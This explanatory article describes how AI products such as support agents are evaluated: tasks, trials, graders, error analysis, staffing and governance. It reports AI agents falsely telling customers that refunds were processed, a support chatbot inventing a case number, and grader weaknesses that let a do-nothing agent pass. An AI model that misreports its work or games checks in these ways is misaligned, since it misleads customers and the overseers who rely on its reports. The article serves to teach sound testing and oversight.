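# Evals in AI product governance: how AI products are tested and monitored, who does it, and what the results can show

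## What is an eval of an AI product?

An eval (short for evaluation) is a test in which a tester gives an AI system defined inputs and scores what it does by a fixed rule. Companies run evals on chatbots, coding assistants and other products that contain a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Evals help a company decide whether a version is good enough to release and, after release, notice when the product gets worse. Outside organisations also run evals, often on the most capable models, where the worry is serious harm as well as poor service.

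An online shop might put an AI agent on its support page. An agent is a language model that can use tools without a person approving each step. The shop's agent can look up an order, check a customer's identity, search the help pages, issue a refund of up to $100 and hand the conversation to a human. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived nine days ago with a cracked lid. The shop's policy is to give a full refund on damaged goods within 30 days, so the agent should check the customer's identity, find the order, refund $60 and tell the customer.

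### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Programmers have tested refund systems for decades. A check might call the refund function with an order number and $60, then confirm that the refunds table has one new row. It gives the same result every time until somebody changes the code. The shop still needs checks like that for the refund function, but they don't cover the part that decides whether to call it.

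An AI product can respond differently to the same input. The same complaint about the same kettle can produce a refund on Monday and a request for photographs on Tuesday, which is why OpenAI's guide for developers, *Evaluation best practices*, calls traditional testing insufficient for AI products. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, but turning it off doesn't remove all the variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of them made up of customer-service requests. Each task was run five times, with randomness set to zero wherever the supplier lets users change it. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it in all five runs, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so. The remaining variation comes from the systems that run the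 models. For example, tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Customers also phrase the same request in different ways, and some models did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

Then there is the trouble of saying what a correct answer looks like. "I've refunded your $60" is fine, and so are a thousand longer and more apologetic versions, so a test that looks for one exact sentence will fail nearly all the good replies. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* uses the example of a tool that invents a motto and a colour palette for a company, where no single correct answer exists at all. Even the right action can be less fixed than it looks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the maker of the Claude models published in January 2026, describes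 a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written. The model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result. (An airline might take a different view of who was right.)

The shop also rents its model from a supplier. When the supplier upgrades the model, the agent may start behaving differently even though the shop has changed nothing. Braintrust's *Why are evals important?*, course material from a company that sells testing tools, lists this among the common problems of AI products. According to Anthropic, evals can cut the time a team spends testing a new model before switching from weeks to days. Anthropic sells models and gains when customers upgrade quickly, but even a cautious shop needs a stored set of tests to learn quickly what an upgrade broke.

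### One test, step by step

Suppose the shop turns the cracked kettle case into a test. In Anthropic's guide, this is a *task*, a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The inputs here are a copy of the database containing the order and a customer for the agent to talk to, usually played by a second language model.

Each attempt at the task is a *trial*. Because results vary, the shop runs several. If the agent handles the kettle correctly in 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets three in a row right is 0.75³, or about 42%. This consistency matters for agents that deal with customers, because people expect the same service every time they write in.

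A trial produces a *transcript*, also called a trace or a trajectory, which records every message, tool call and tool result, and any intermediate reasoning. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the kettle example, the outcome is whether the refunds table contains $60 against the right order.

A *grader* is the code, model or person that scores some aspect of the trial. Anthropic's guide happens to sketch a set of graders for a very similar case, a refund for a frustrated customer:

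- Code checks the database for a ticket marked "resolved" and a refund marked "processed".
- Code searches the transcript for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation message.
- Code enforces a limit of ten turns.
- A language model with a written rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

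None of the coded checks would catch an agent that refunded $100 for a $60 kettle. The sketch is only an illustration, but the gap is realistic. In simulated customer service, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation across all the models. The shop should add a check on the exact amount. It also has to decide how to combine the graders' results. A correct but curt refund fails if every grader must pass, but may well pass if only a weighted total counts.

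The term *harness* is used for two different pieces of software. The agent harness lets the model act by feeding in the customer's message, carrying out the tool calls and returning the results. The evaluation harness runs the tests, records the transcripts, applies the graders and adds up the scores. A *suite* is a collection of tasks with a shared purpose. For example, a support agent's suite might cover refunds, cancellations and handovers to human staff.

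### What the agent writes and what the database holds

The reason for separating transcript from outcome is that an agent can write "your refund is processed" when no refund exists.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. A program had already compared the final database in each conversation with the correct one and found that 1,730 conversations had failed. Advani used the wording of the agent's last message to separate claims of success ("has been processed") from admissions of failure ("I'm unable to"), then checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. In 616 of the failures, the agent had claimed a success that the database didn't show. These false claims occurred in 45% of failures in the airline conversations and 48% in the retail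 ones, or roughly one in ten of all conversations in those two settings.

The rate varied widely by model, from 13% to 79% of failures, and newer models may do better. It also fell to 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. That check may explain the drop, but the telecom set contained only 15 such cases and also differed from the others in other ways, and Advani doesn't claim to have found the cause.

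This also appears to happen outside simulations. In 2026 the television station KIRO 7 reported on a man in Washington State who was trying to fix a payment problem with Facebook's support chatbot. The bot wrote that it was escalating his case and gave him a case number. When he pressed it, the bot wrote that it had made the number up and had created no ticket. The later message is no better evidence than the earlier one, because both are just text from the same bot. Only Meta's ticket database could show whether a ticket was created, and Meta did not answer the station's questions by its deadline.

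Some evals check what an agent does as well as what it says. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of simulated retail and airline conversations, includes databases of users, orders and reservations that the agent can read and change. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes in the same two settings of the successor, τ²-bench, only if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has told the customer everything essential. An agent that refunds a purchase without telling the customer therefore fails.

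Checking the outcome isn't enough either. If the agent skips the identity check and the customer happens to be genuine, the database will still look correct. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that between 27% and 78% of reported successes on τ-bench involved some breach of procedure. Anthropic generally advises grading what the agent produced rather than the route it took, because a rigid list of steps can fail valid solutions that nobody thought of. Its own refund example still requires an identity check, which is consistent with that advice if the shop grades only the steps that are requirements in their own right.

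### Testing a model and testing a product

People use the word "evals" for several things, and misunderstand each other as a result. OpenAI's guide lists three uses: public benchmarks that compare models in isolation, standard numerical scores for comparing texts, and tests that a developer writes for one application. Elsewhere, OpenAI uses "contextual evals" for tests made to fit one organisation's workflow or product.

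*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model-level evaluation, which is mostly about what a language model can do on benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system in its context of use. For the shop, that means the model, the instructions it receives (the prompt), the search over help pages that supplies it with facts (retrieval), the chat window, and the customers with their typos and half-explained problems.

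The parts of a product other than its model can greatly affect how well it performs. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), AI coding systems had to build customer-service agents from a business's own records, choosing from a menu of about twenty models and keeping to a budget per conversation. The best AI builder's agents passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, while reference agents that an expert built with AI help under the same constraints passed 82.2%.

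The comparison favors the human expert, who already knew the correct policies, while the AI builders had to find them. But it is a fairly good demonstration of what a product adds to a model. On the largest banking tasks, the AI builders opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files, so their agents didn't have the bank's rules, whichever model they used. Even the top model on a leaderboard will make a bad support agent if it isn't given the refund policy. In the telecom tasks, a one-line hint about how to structure the agent raised the score from 31% to 67%.

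The 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025 seem to have learned this from experience. Some used leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model, but none ran the big benchmark suites on their finished products, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. The drawback of product-level tests is that they don't show which part of the product caused a failure. When the agent refuses a valid refund, the shop knows that the product failed, but not whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault. For this reason, many of the interviewees had results they couldn't act on.

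### From "handles refunds properly" to a pass mark

Van der Maden and colleagues also separate four decisions that people tend to run together. The refund agent gives a line for each (the figures are invented):

| Term | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The quality that matters | Customers get the refunds that the policy promises them, and no others |
| Measurement | The way to observe it | Compare the refunds table with the correct entries after each test conversation |
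| Metric | The number that comes out | Share of trials in which the two match |
| Criterion | The standard that number must meet | At least 98% |

Things can go wrong on any row while the others are fine. A customer who had to ask four times before getting the $60 counts as a success by this measurement, so if the shop also cares about customers' effort, it has to measure that separately. The 98% is a choice about how much harm is acceptable. If the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month and the test result carries over to real customers (which it may not), 98% means 200 mistakes a month, and the shop has to decide whether that is tolerable because testing can't settle it.

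### Kinds of eval

A quality eval tests whether the shop's agent does its job well. A safety eval tests whether the agent can cause harm, for example whether a stranger can talk it into refunding someone else's order or revealing an address. Testers want quality cases that resemble normal traffic, but safety cases that show the worst that could plausibly happen. In its advice on outside testing, OpenAI recommends that anyone testing safeguards try to produce the strongest credible attack. Averages are also less informative for safety. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent score.

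The shop should expect different scores from capability evals and regression evals. A capability eval contains tasks that the agent still struggles with, perhaps an order paid for partly by gift card, and its pass rate should start low so that the team has something to improve. A regression eval contains tasks that the agent already does well, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means that something has broken. Anthropic suggests moving tasks from the capability eval to the regression eval once the agent has mastered them. People who test the most powerful models often use "capability" in a different sense, to mean an ability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computer networks.

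The third distinction is where the conversations come from. Offline evaluation uses stored or invented cases, so the shop can run thousands of kettle complaints overnight without affecting customers. Online evaluation scores real use, through automated checks on live conversations, customer ratings, or experiments that give two groups of customers different versions. Real customers bring up problems that no test writer imagined, but their conversations have no reference answers to score against, and at least one customer has already experienced a problem by the time the shop finds it.

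An eval can fit several of these labels at once. For example, the shop is running an offline regression eval for safety if, after every change to the prompt, it reruns a hundred scripted attempts to obtain a stranger's refund.

### What governance means here

Governance of an AI product determines who may make each decision, what evidence they need, and what they must record. The shop might let its support team reword the prompt as long as the regression suite passes. Raising the refund limit from $100 to $500 might require approval from the head of finance, who must first see safety results at the new limit. In both cases, whoever makes the decision files a note with the agent's version, the scores, any failures they accepted, and their name. If a customer later receives the same refund twice, the note shows whether anyone had tested for that and who decided the agent was good enough.

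Rabanser and colleagues similarly propose that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to full use, much as an aircraft needs certification before it carries passengers. The requirements would also depend on how independently the agent acts. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a clerk who approves each payment. Without the clerk, every error reaches a customer or the shop's bank account. They also warn that a company could treat a good reliability score as enough to justify release, when it is only one of the requirements.

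Practice in 2025 was much looser than this. The people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used evaluation results to argue for funding, to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act and to judge risks, and one said that "the right evaluation strategy has to be proportional to what is at stake". But most had not yet turned their informal checks into a repeatable process. One, who worked on case-management software, said the team's evaluations had not been systematic and so had not influenced the design at all.

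## Who does this work inside companies, and how did it become a job?

At many companies, the people who build an AI product also test it, alongside their other work. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Nineteen left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging the results. Seventeen had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. Anthropic and Google, however, now have teams dedicated to evaluation. The name for the job, the guides to it and the paid courses all date from 2023 or later, but the work borrows from older kinds of testing.

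### What the job borrowed

Evals most closely resemble ordinary software testing. Programmers write unit tests, small automatic checks that run whenever somebody changes the code. AI product teams have copied the practice of keeping a set of test cases and adding a new one when they find a bug, but the requirement that every test pass hasn't carried over. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were putting language models into products. One complained that engineers expected every case in a benchmark to pass, as unit tests must. This interviewee thought 63 failures could be perfectly fine, because they showed the limits of the system. Another said the hardest thing was answering "What is a bug?", which had started many arguments.

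Benchmarks come from machine-learning research, where people compare models on a shared set of questions with known answers. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. Researchers expect models to fail some questions, since a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to rank them. That expectation suits AI products better than the unit tester's expectation that every test will pass, but benchmark questions rarely cover a company's own policies, such as its refund policy.

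In 2011, US regulators told banks that the people who validate a model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default, should have some independence from its developers and enough standing to get problems fixed. Algorithm audits added the practice of comparing error rates between groups instead of relying on the average. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

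It is hard to tell whether today's evals teams learned these practices from banks and auditors or developed them on their own. Companies still differ on how independent testers should be from the people who build the product.

### How the job got its name

*GPT-4*, OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of the model, also introduced OpenAI Evals, free software for creating and running benchmarks. OpenAI used it to find weaknesses in its models and to catch regressions, and hoped that outsiders would send in tests the models failed. Its own example was a set of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong. So the software was mostly meant for testing models, but the payments company Stripe had already applied it to a product, using it alongside human checks to measure the accuracy of a documentation tool. OpenAI has since built a hosted version, which it recommends over the original.

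A year later, Hamel Husain's *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (2024) applied the idea to products. Husain, an independent consultant, had worked on Lucy, an AI assistant for estate agents. At first the team improved Lucy quickly by rewording its instructions. Then progress stalled, because each fix caused a new failure elsewhere and the team had little way to tell how well Lucy worked except by trying it out. They ended up with hundreds of quick automatic checks, such as whether a search for homes returned the expected number of listings and whether internal ID codes leaked into the reply. People then read the conversations to find what the checks had missed.

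Husain wrote that the root cause of unsuccessful AI products is almost always the lack of a robust evaluation system. This is the impression of a consultant who sells help with evaluation, but his writing met a demand. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer with a widely read blog, had known for a while that his own projects needed more than "vibe checks", meaning trying a few prompts and judging by feel, but had lacked a thorough guide. By July 2025, Husain and Shreya Shankar had been running a paid course called AI Evals For Engineers & PMs for some months (Willison, 2025). PMs are product managers, who decide what a product should do and don't normally write software tests.

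*New IT roles emerge to tackle AI evaluation* (February 2026), an article in the trade magazine CIO.com, covers several ways companies staff this work. Yasmeen Ahmad of Google Cloud described evaluation teams that sit inside the groups building agents, so that testing and building happen together. Maksim Hodar, chief information officer of the software firm Innowise, had seen companies form evaluation task forces from data architects, security officers and compliance leads they already employed. Noe Ramos of Agiloft, which sells contract management software, thought the roles were emerging "more as a capability than as formalized titles". Her own team includes two leads and an engineer who works on agents, and none of their job titles mentions evaluation. Ahmad, Hodar and Ramos all work for technology vendors, and the article has no counts, so it is weak evidence of how common such teams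 are.

Firmer evidence comes from *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, for which Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 more. Several interviewees called evaluation the hardest and most resource-intensive part of their work. One described a research team that helped product teams build their own benchmarks for "almost every feature". Another had a data-science team that ran evaluations after every deployment. But 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies, which can afford such teams. The interviews also show specialised jobs merging, with one person training the model, building the agent around it and writing both the front end and the back end of the product.

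### Who does what

At Anthropic, dedicated evals teams own the core infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. The company settled on this arrangement after trying several approaches.

In the online shop, a small central team would maintain the evaluation harness, the copy of the order database and the stored transcripts. The kettle case would come from somebody in customer support, who knows that a cracked lid counts as damage and that customers often describe it as "a bit wonky". Anthropic encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, using its coding agent Claude Code to do the programming. It also argues that writing a task exposes vague requirements, since two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about what the agent should do in an unusual case.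 The arrangement seems sensible, but Anthropic sells the coding agent and doesn't explain what went wrong with the alternatives.

Tools may make the split easier to maintain, though someone still has to know what a good answer is. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain describes commands that Anthropic has added to Claude Code to help developers build evals and check their graders.

Central infrastructure can also leave a product team without the data it needs. One engineer at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues about a dashboard that sometimes had no data for the previous two weeks. Nobody on the engineer's team had proper access to the system behind it, so they had to find and pester someone elsewhere in the company. In the survey that followed the interviews, 43.1% of respondents reported broadly similar constraints.

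Microsoft's teams often asked data scientists to help write the tests, because they were better at spotting patterns in failures and judging whether the test cases covered enough situations. About a third of the respondents had tried this. An engineer on a team without a data scientist said nobody could explain why things went wrong.

Other people label outputs as good or bad. Companies sometimes hire annotators for this, but in these accounts the labeller is usually a colleague or a specialist. On one of Husain's projects, a colleague named Phillip received a spreadsheet every few days and graded 25 to 50 answers, with written criticisms, which Husain used to align an automatic grader with Phillip's judgement. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one company had interior designers score its product's accuracy, and another had lawyers check legal answers. Specialists are expensive,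 and colleagues recruited as testers found the task "actually quite boring".

Risk and compliance staff mostly receive results, and sometimes they can refuse them. At Microsoft in 2024, every feature that used a language model needed approval from the company's Deployment Safety Board before release. Teams had to go back to the board after any significant change, such as a switch to a new model. This is the closest example in these studies to the independent validation that regulators ask of banks, although the board belongs to the same company. Interviewees found the process slow and heavy on paperwork. Other specialists at Microsoft helped teams prepare by explaining the requirements and going through their prompts and safeguards with them.

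### How teams test in practice

The Microsoft survey is the earliest large study of this work, and people often misquote its figures. 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in testing, and 36.3% reported that teams lacked proper evaluation mechanisms or used them inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues instead report that 76.6% of all effort was manual and that 36.3% of teams had proper mechanisms, which the survey doesn't support. The response rate was under 3%, and only 182 of the 332 responses covered language models. The survey shows that hand-checking was common at Microsoft in 2024, but not how many hours it took.

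A year later, people were still doing much of the checking. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents in use or in pilots, through 20 case studies and survey responses about 86 systems. Of these agents, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks and relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Part of the reason may be that human checking took little extra effort. About half of the agents served their company's own employees. Even the customer-facing ones typically assisted an expert who looked at the output anyway, whereas the shop's refund agent has no such expert.

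Van der Maden and colleagues went into more detail about what the checking consists of. Their 19 interviewees included designers, researchers and two people in marketing as well as engineers and data scientists, and most had no dedicated infrastructure for evaluation. From the interviews, the researchers identified ten practices:

| Practice | Example | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Trying prompts and judging by feel | 12 |
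| User feedback | Thumbs up or down; watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert review | Lawyers checking legal accuracy | 15 |
| Automated tests | Scores from code or from another language model | 13 |
| Working out criteria | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking one number that managers can follow | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | A shared test platform | 11 |
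| Agreeing on aims | A workshop on what the team is measuring | 13 |
| Documenting | Cards that define each metric | 6 |
| Advocating | Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

Vibe checks can be orderly. A designer working on a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud, asked whether each sounded like a real person and gave marks out of ten in a "gigantic spreadsheet". Watching users also revealed things that scores would not have shown. In one session, the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff took it for a bug, but the user was delighted.

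The last three rows of the table are more or less office politics, and they affect the numbers from the other seven. One interviewee called a meeting to settle what the team meant by quality and found that the designers and product managers were thinking of the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. The team chose "groundedness", which is whether an answer is supported by the customer's documents. They chose it partly because it was the option that people "were rejecting the least", which is a poor but probably common reason for choosing what to measure.

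Van der Maden and colleagues argue that teams will continue to judge by feel, because some qualities are hard to measure and reasonable users disagree about them. Nahar and colleagues treated manual work more as a burden that better methods might remove. Microsoft's teams had far more infrastructure than the 19 interviewees and still did a lot by hand, which supports the view that judging by feel will continue. The experience of people who build coding agents also supports it, even though a program can run the code to see whether it works. One of them told Lyu and colleagues that the best programmers stand out by their taste, which nobody knows how to define or measure. However, some failures, such as a missing refund, are not matters of taste, and where a team can write a simple check, it may be relying on feel only because nobody has had time to write one.

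### Results that nobody can act on

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem that van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap".

Sometimes the result is too vague to act on. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team hadn't noticed this and agreed that it needed fixing, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone of the prompt, the bot's persona, the length of its replies or the whole flow of the conversation. In other cases the result is precise but its cause is unclear, because an AI product has many adjustable parts that affect one another, including the prompt, the model, the randomness setting and the search over documents. One designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve if you don't know what caused it.

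The interviewee whose team had settled on groundedness then asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer, and the best reply was "we'll monitor for trends". When the interviewee asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. This problem is somewhat different from not knowing which part to fix. The team had a construct, a measurement and a metric, but no criterion, and apparently no one whose job was to set one.

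Van der Maden and colleagues draw three strategies from the teams that coped better. The first is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each part of the product, the team writes down the most likely failure, how they would notice it and what they could change in response. The shop might expect its search to fetch last year's refund policy, and add a check for which version the agent used. One interviewee's team listed things that must never happen, derived requirements from the list and tied each test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met.

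The researchers also advise teams to keep a running record of what they learn. Experts should explain why an answer is wrong instead of just marking it wrong, and a weekly half-hour meeting can update the criteria. One team said such records had saved it weeks. A team should also change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and note whether it kept the change. Another team often threw everything out and started again when it couldn't isolate a problem.

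These strategies are reasonable, but nobody has tested them. They come from related research and from what a few people said had worked for them. Changing one thing at a time is slow when the fault lies in a combination of parts, as one interviewee described. Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, each small change also needs several trials to show whether it helped. The strategies are of limited use when no manager is willing to decide what happens at 0.5.

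### The argument over the word

In an essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the writers say they have "started to really hate the term" evals because people use it for completely different things. In their examples, "We should build evals" usually means that a team wants one language model to grade another's answers, while "How are GPT-5.2 evals looking?" is a question about benchmarks. "How many evals do you have?" could be about test cases or metrics.

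They worry mainly that the word makes a long process sound like something a company can install. A company sets up a dashboard of automatic graders, perhaps never checked against human judgement, and believes it has dealt with quality. The writers want the company to define a good answer, test the product against that definition before release, monitor how it performs with real customers, and feed the failures back into the tests for as long as the product exists.

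Husain, who did much to popularize evals, wrote in answers collected from the course that evaluation is part of development, much as debugging is, and isn't "a distinct line item". If evaluation is a separate function, its findings may come too late to affect a release. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described arriving late with findings, pointing out problems without solutions, and watching everyone decide to release anyway and "deal with it later".

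But when everyone shares responsibility for evaluation, it tends to lose out to work with a deadline. Ten of the 19 interviewees had to campaign inside their own companies for evaluation to happen. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that people spend a lot of time building realistic test environments, but others see only "a dataset and a score" at the end. A named function gives this work a budget and someone to defend it. The evidence seems to support naming an owner more strongly than creating a separate department, though none of these studies compared the products of companies with and without evals teams. A company with four engineers could give the job to one of them for a day a week, if support staff write the test cases and someone in charge agrees in advance what will happen after a bad score.

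Safety testing is harder to leave to the builders. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce an agent's performance, even when they recognised the danger. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one said. A tester who works alongside the builders, shares their deadline and reports to the same manager is under the same pressure, which is a good reason to let someone outside the team, such as Microsoft's board, refuse a release.

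## How does an evaluation pipeline work?

An evaluation pipeline is a repeatable process for testing a product. The company, often starting from a complaint, collects test cases, runs the product on them, scores the results and passes the scores to whoever decides on a release.

*Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) gives an example of a failure that customers would complain about. In a simulated conversation, a customer of the food delivery company reports that an $18 order never arrived and asks for a refund to the original payment method. The support chatbot instead adds $18 in DoorDash credits to the account. When the customer objects, the bot admits the mistake but says it can't turn the credits into a card refund.

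Suppose the online shop's agent does the same to a real customer. Its refund tool can send money to a card or issue store credit. A customer asks for a $60 refund to her card for a cracked kettle, gets store credit instead, and complains.

### Reading the transcripts

The shop can't tell from one complaint whether the problem was a fluke. To find out, people review the complaint and a sample of transcripts, sort the failures into types, and count how many there are of each. This is called error analysis.

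*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure for error analysis. Someone who knows the business reads at least 30 transcripts and writes a free-form note on each, normally about the first thing that went wrong, since an early mistake can cause later ones. The reviewer then groups similar notes into categories and counts the notes in each. After the first 30 transcripts, an AI agent can search the rest for more failures of the same kinds, and the reviewer accepts or rejects what it finds. The reviewer stops when new transcripts no longer add or change a category. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied transcripts.

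In the shop example, the notes "gave credit, she wanted card" and "never asked how to pay" might be grouped under "wrong refund method", with 11 cases in 100, too many to be a fluke. A team that had written its scoring rubric first would probably have covered politeness and accuracy and missed this problem. Husain (2026) calls writing the rubric before looking at any data a common mistake in *Automating Error Analysis*.

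The first failure in a transcript is sometimes harmless because the agent recovers from it. If the shop's agent opened the wrong order, noticed and then opened the right one, that mistake doesn't explain the store credit. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failed agent runs, therefore looks for the "critical failure step", the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover.

Language models can speed this work up, but handing all of it to them is risky. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) gives the example of a model that files users' complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, so nobody notices how many people find the product slow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on failures in teams of agents, in which the best automated method identified the step at fault only 14.2% of the time. A later method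 reached 36.2%. Newer models may do much better, and a single refund agent is easier to diagnose than a team, but somebody at the shop still has to decide what counts as a failure.

Error analysis can also miss failures if people read only the transcripts of conversations that customers complained about, because customers complain only about what they notice. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, an agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. It chose the right account and the right tool, and reported success, but it saved the setting as the wrong type of data. A real user would have had no reason to check. The shop should therefore also read conversations that drew no complaints.

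### Writing the task

The next step is to turn the failure into a task that anyone can rerun. At DoorDash, a language model extracts the customer's story, temperament and wishes from a real support transcript. A second language model uses these details to play the customer, while stand-ins for the company's systems supply matching order data. Each transcript produces one scenario, so a developer can trace every test back to a real case.

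Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Good sources are the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks the team already does by hand before a release. A set this small can be enough early in an agent's development, when most changes have large effects. As the agent matures, detecting smaller effects takes more tasks or harder ones.

A task is clear enough if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a given attempt. If the simulated customer writes "I want my money back", one support worker might count store credit as a refund and another might not. The shop can remove the ambiguity by having the customer ask for the money "back on my card". The task should also tell the agent everything the grader will require. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, found that an agent could fail for saving a script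 in the wrong place when the instructions hadn't specified one.

The author should also write a *reference solution*, a known correct attempt that should pass every grader. Here the agent checks the customer's identity, finds the order, refunds $60 to the card and tells her. If this attempt fails, the task or a grader is broken. According to Anthropic, when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken.

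A reference solution doesn't help if its author misunderstood the request. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a task in τ²-bench in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the stored answer, $1,628, included the cancelled flights. Such faults are hard to remove. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, notes that the original still contains unsolvable tasks after revision.

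### Testing when the agent should not act

A test suite that contains only customers who deserve card refunds will favour an agent that gives everyone a card refund. Anthropic had to avoid this problem when it tested web search in its Claude app. Testing only questions that needed a search, such as the weather, might have led to a model that searched for nearly everything, so the team also included questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

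The shop needs test cases for a customer who broke the kettle herself, one who is on day 31 of a 30-day limit, and one who paid with a gift card and wants the money sent to her bank card, which the policy forbids.

An agent that does nothing can pass some of these tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty replies on the airline tasks of τ-bench. This agent passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model. In the tasks it passed, the agent was supposed to refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checked that the database was unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a similar fault in τ²-bench, where an agent passed a task after handing the customer to a human without making the two returns the customer had asked for.

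Running a do-nothing agent through the suite is an easy precaution to take before trusting any score. For the day 31 customer, the graders should also require that the agent looked up the order and explained the refusal.

### Choosing the graders

The shop's specification for the kettle task could look like this:

```yaml
task: kettle_refund_to_card
customer: >
  Kettle arrived 9 days ago with a cracked lid.
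  Wants the $60 back on her card, not as store credit.
start: fresh copy of the database, no refunds on this order
trials: 5
graders:
  database:                # code, must pass
    refunds: one new row, amount 60.00, method card
    other_orders: unchanged
  transcript:              # code, must pass
    identity_check: before the refund
    max_turns: 10
  rubric:                  # language model: yes, no or unknown
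    - Told the customer where the money will go and when
    - Wrote nothing that contradicts the refund policy
```

The database check would have caught the original failure. It also covers other customers' orders, because Zhu and colleagues advise checking for changes outside the task as well as inside it. The "unknown" option comes from Anthropic, which found that a grading model may make up a verdict if it has no such option.

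The three kinds of grader have different costs and make different mistakes:

| Grader | Cost | Speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Almost nothing per trial, once written | Usually well under a second | Rejects correct results in an unexpected form; passes faults that nobody wrote a check for |
| Language model | At least one model call per trial | Seconds | Gives different verdicts on different runs; accepts a claim of success without evidence |
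| Person | The wages of someone who knows the subject | Minutes per trial | Gets tired; disagrees with other reviewers |

Vaghasiya and colleagues checked the grading on four public benchmarks. Three experts reviewed 496 agent runs, at about 10.8 minutes per run, and disagreed with the official verdict on 18.5% of them. The error rates were 9.8% and 20% on the two benchmarks graded mainly by code, and 13.5% and 30.5% on the two graded by language models. The benchmarks contained different tasks, so these rates aren't a clean comparison of the two kinds of grader, but they are fairly strong evidence that neither should be trusted without checking. Scores on the benchmark with the 30.5% error rate were also unstable. They ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 complete reruns with the same model and settings, partly because the grader wrote a new rubric each time and partly because the agent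 behaved differently.

In one proposed design, code checks the facts first. A language model then judges only what code can't, such as whether an explanation was adequate, and it can't overturn a failed check. This design agreed with experts in 95.5% of 420 verdicts, and all 19 errors were too strict. The benchmark was its developers' own, so agreement may be lower on other test suites. For a refund agent, though, it seems clearly right to err on the strict side, since a polite message doesn't make up for a missing $60. The shop must still check the language model's verdicts against human ones before relying on its rubric.

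### Results, steps and partial credit

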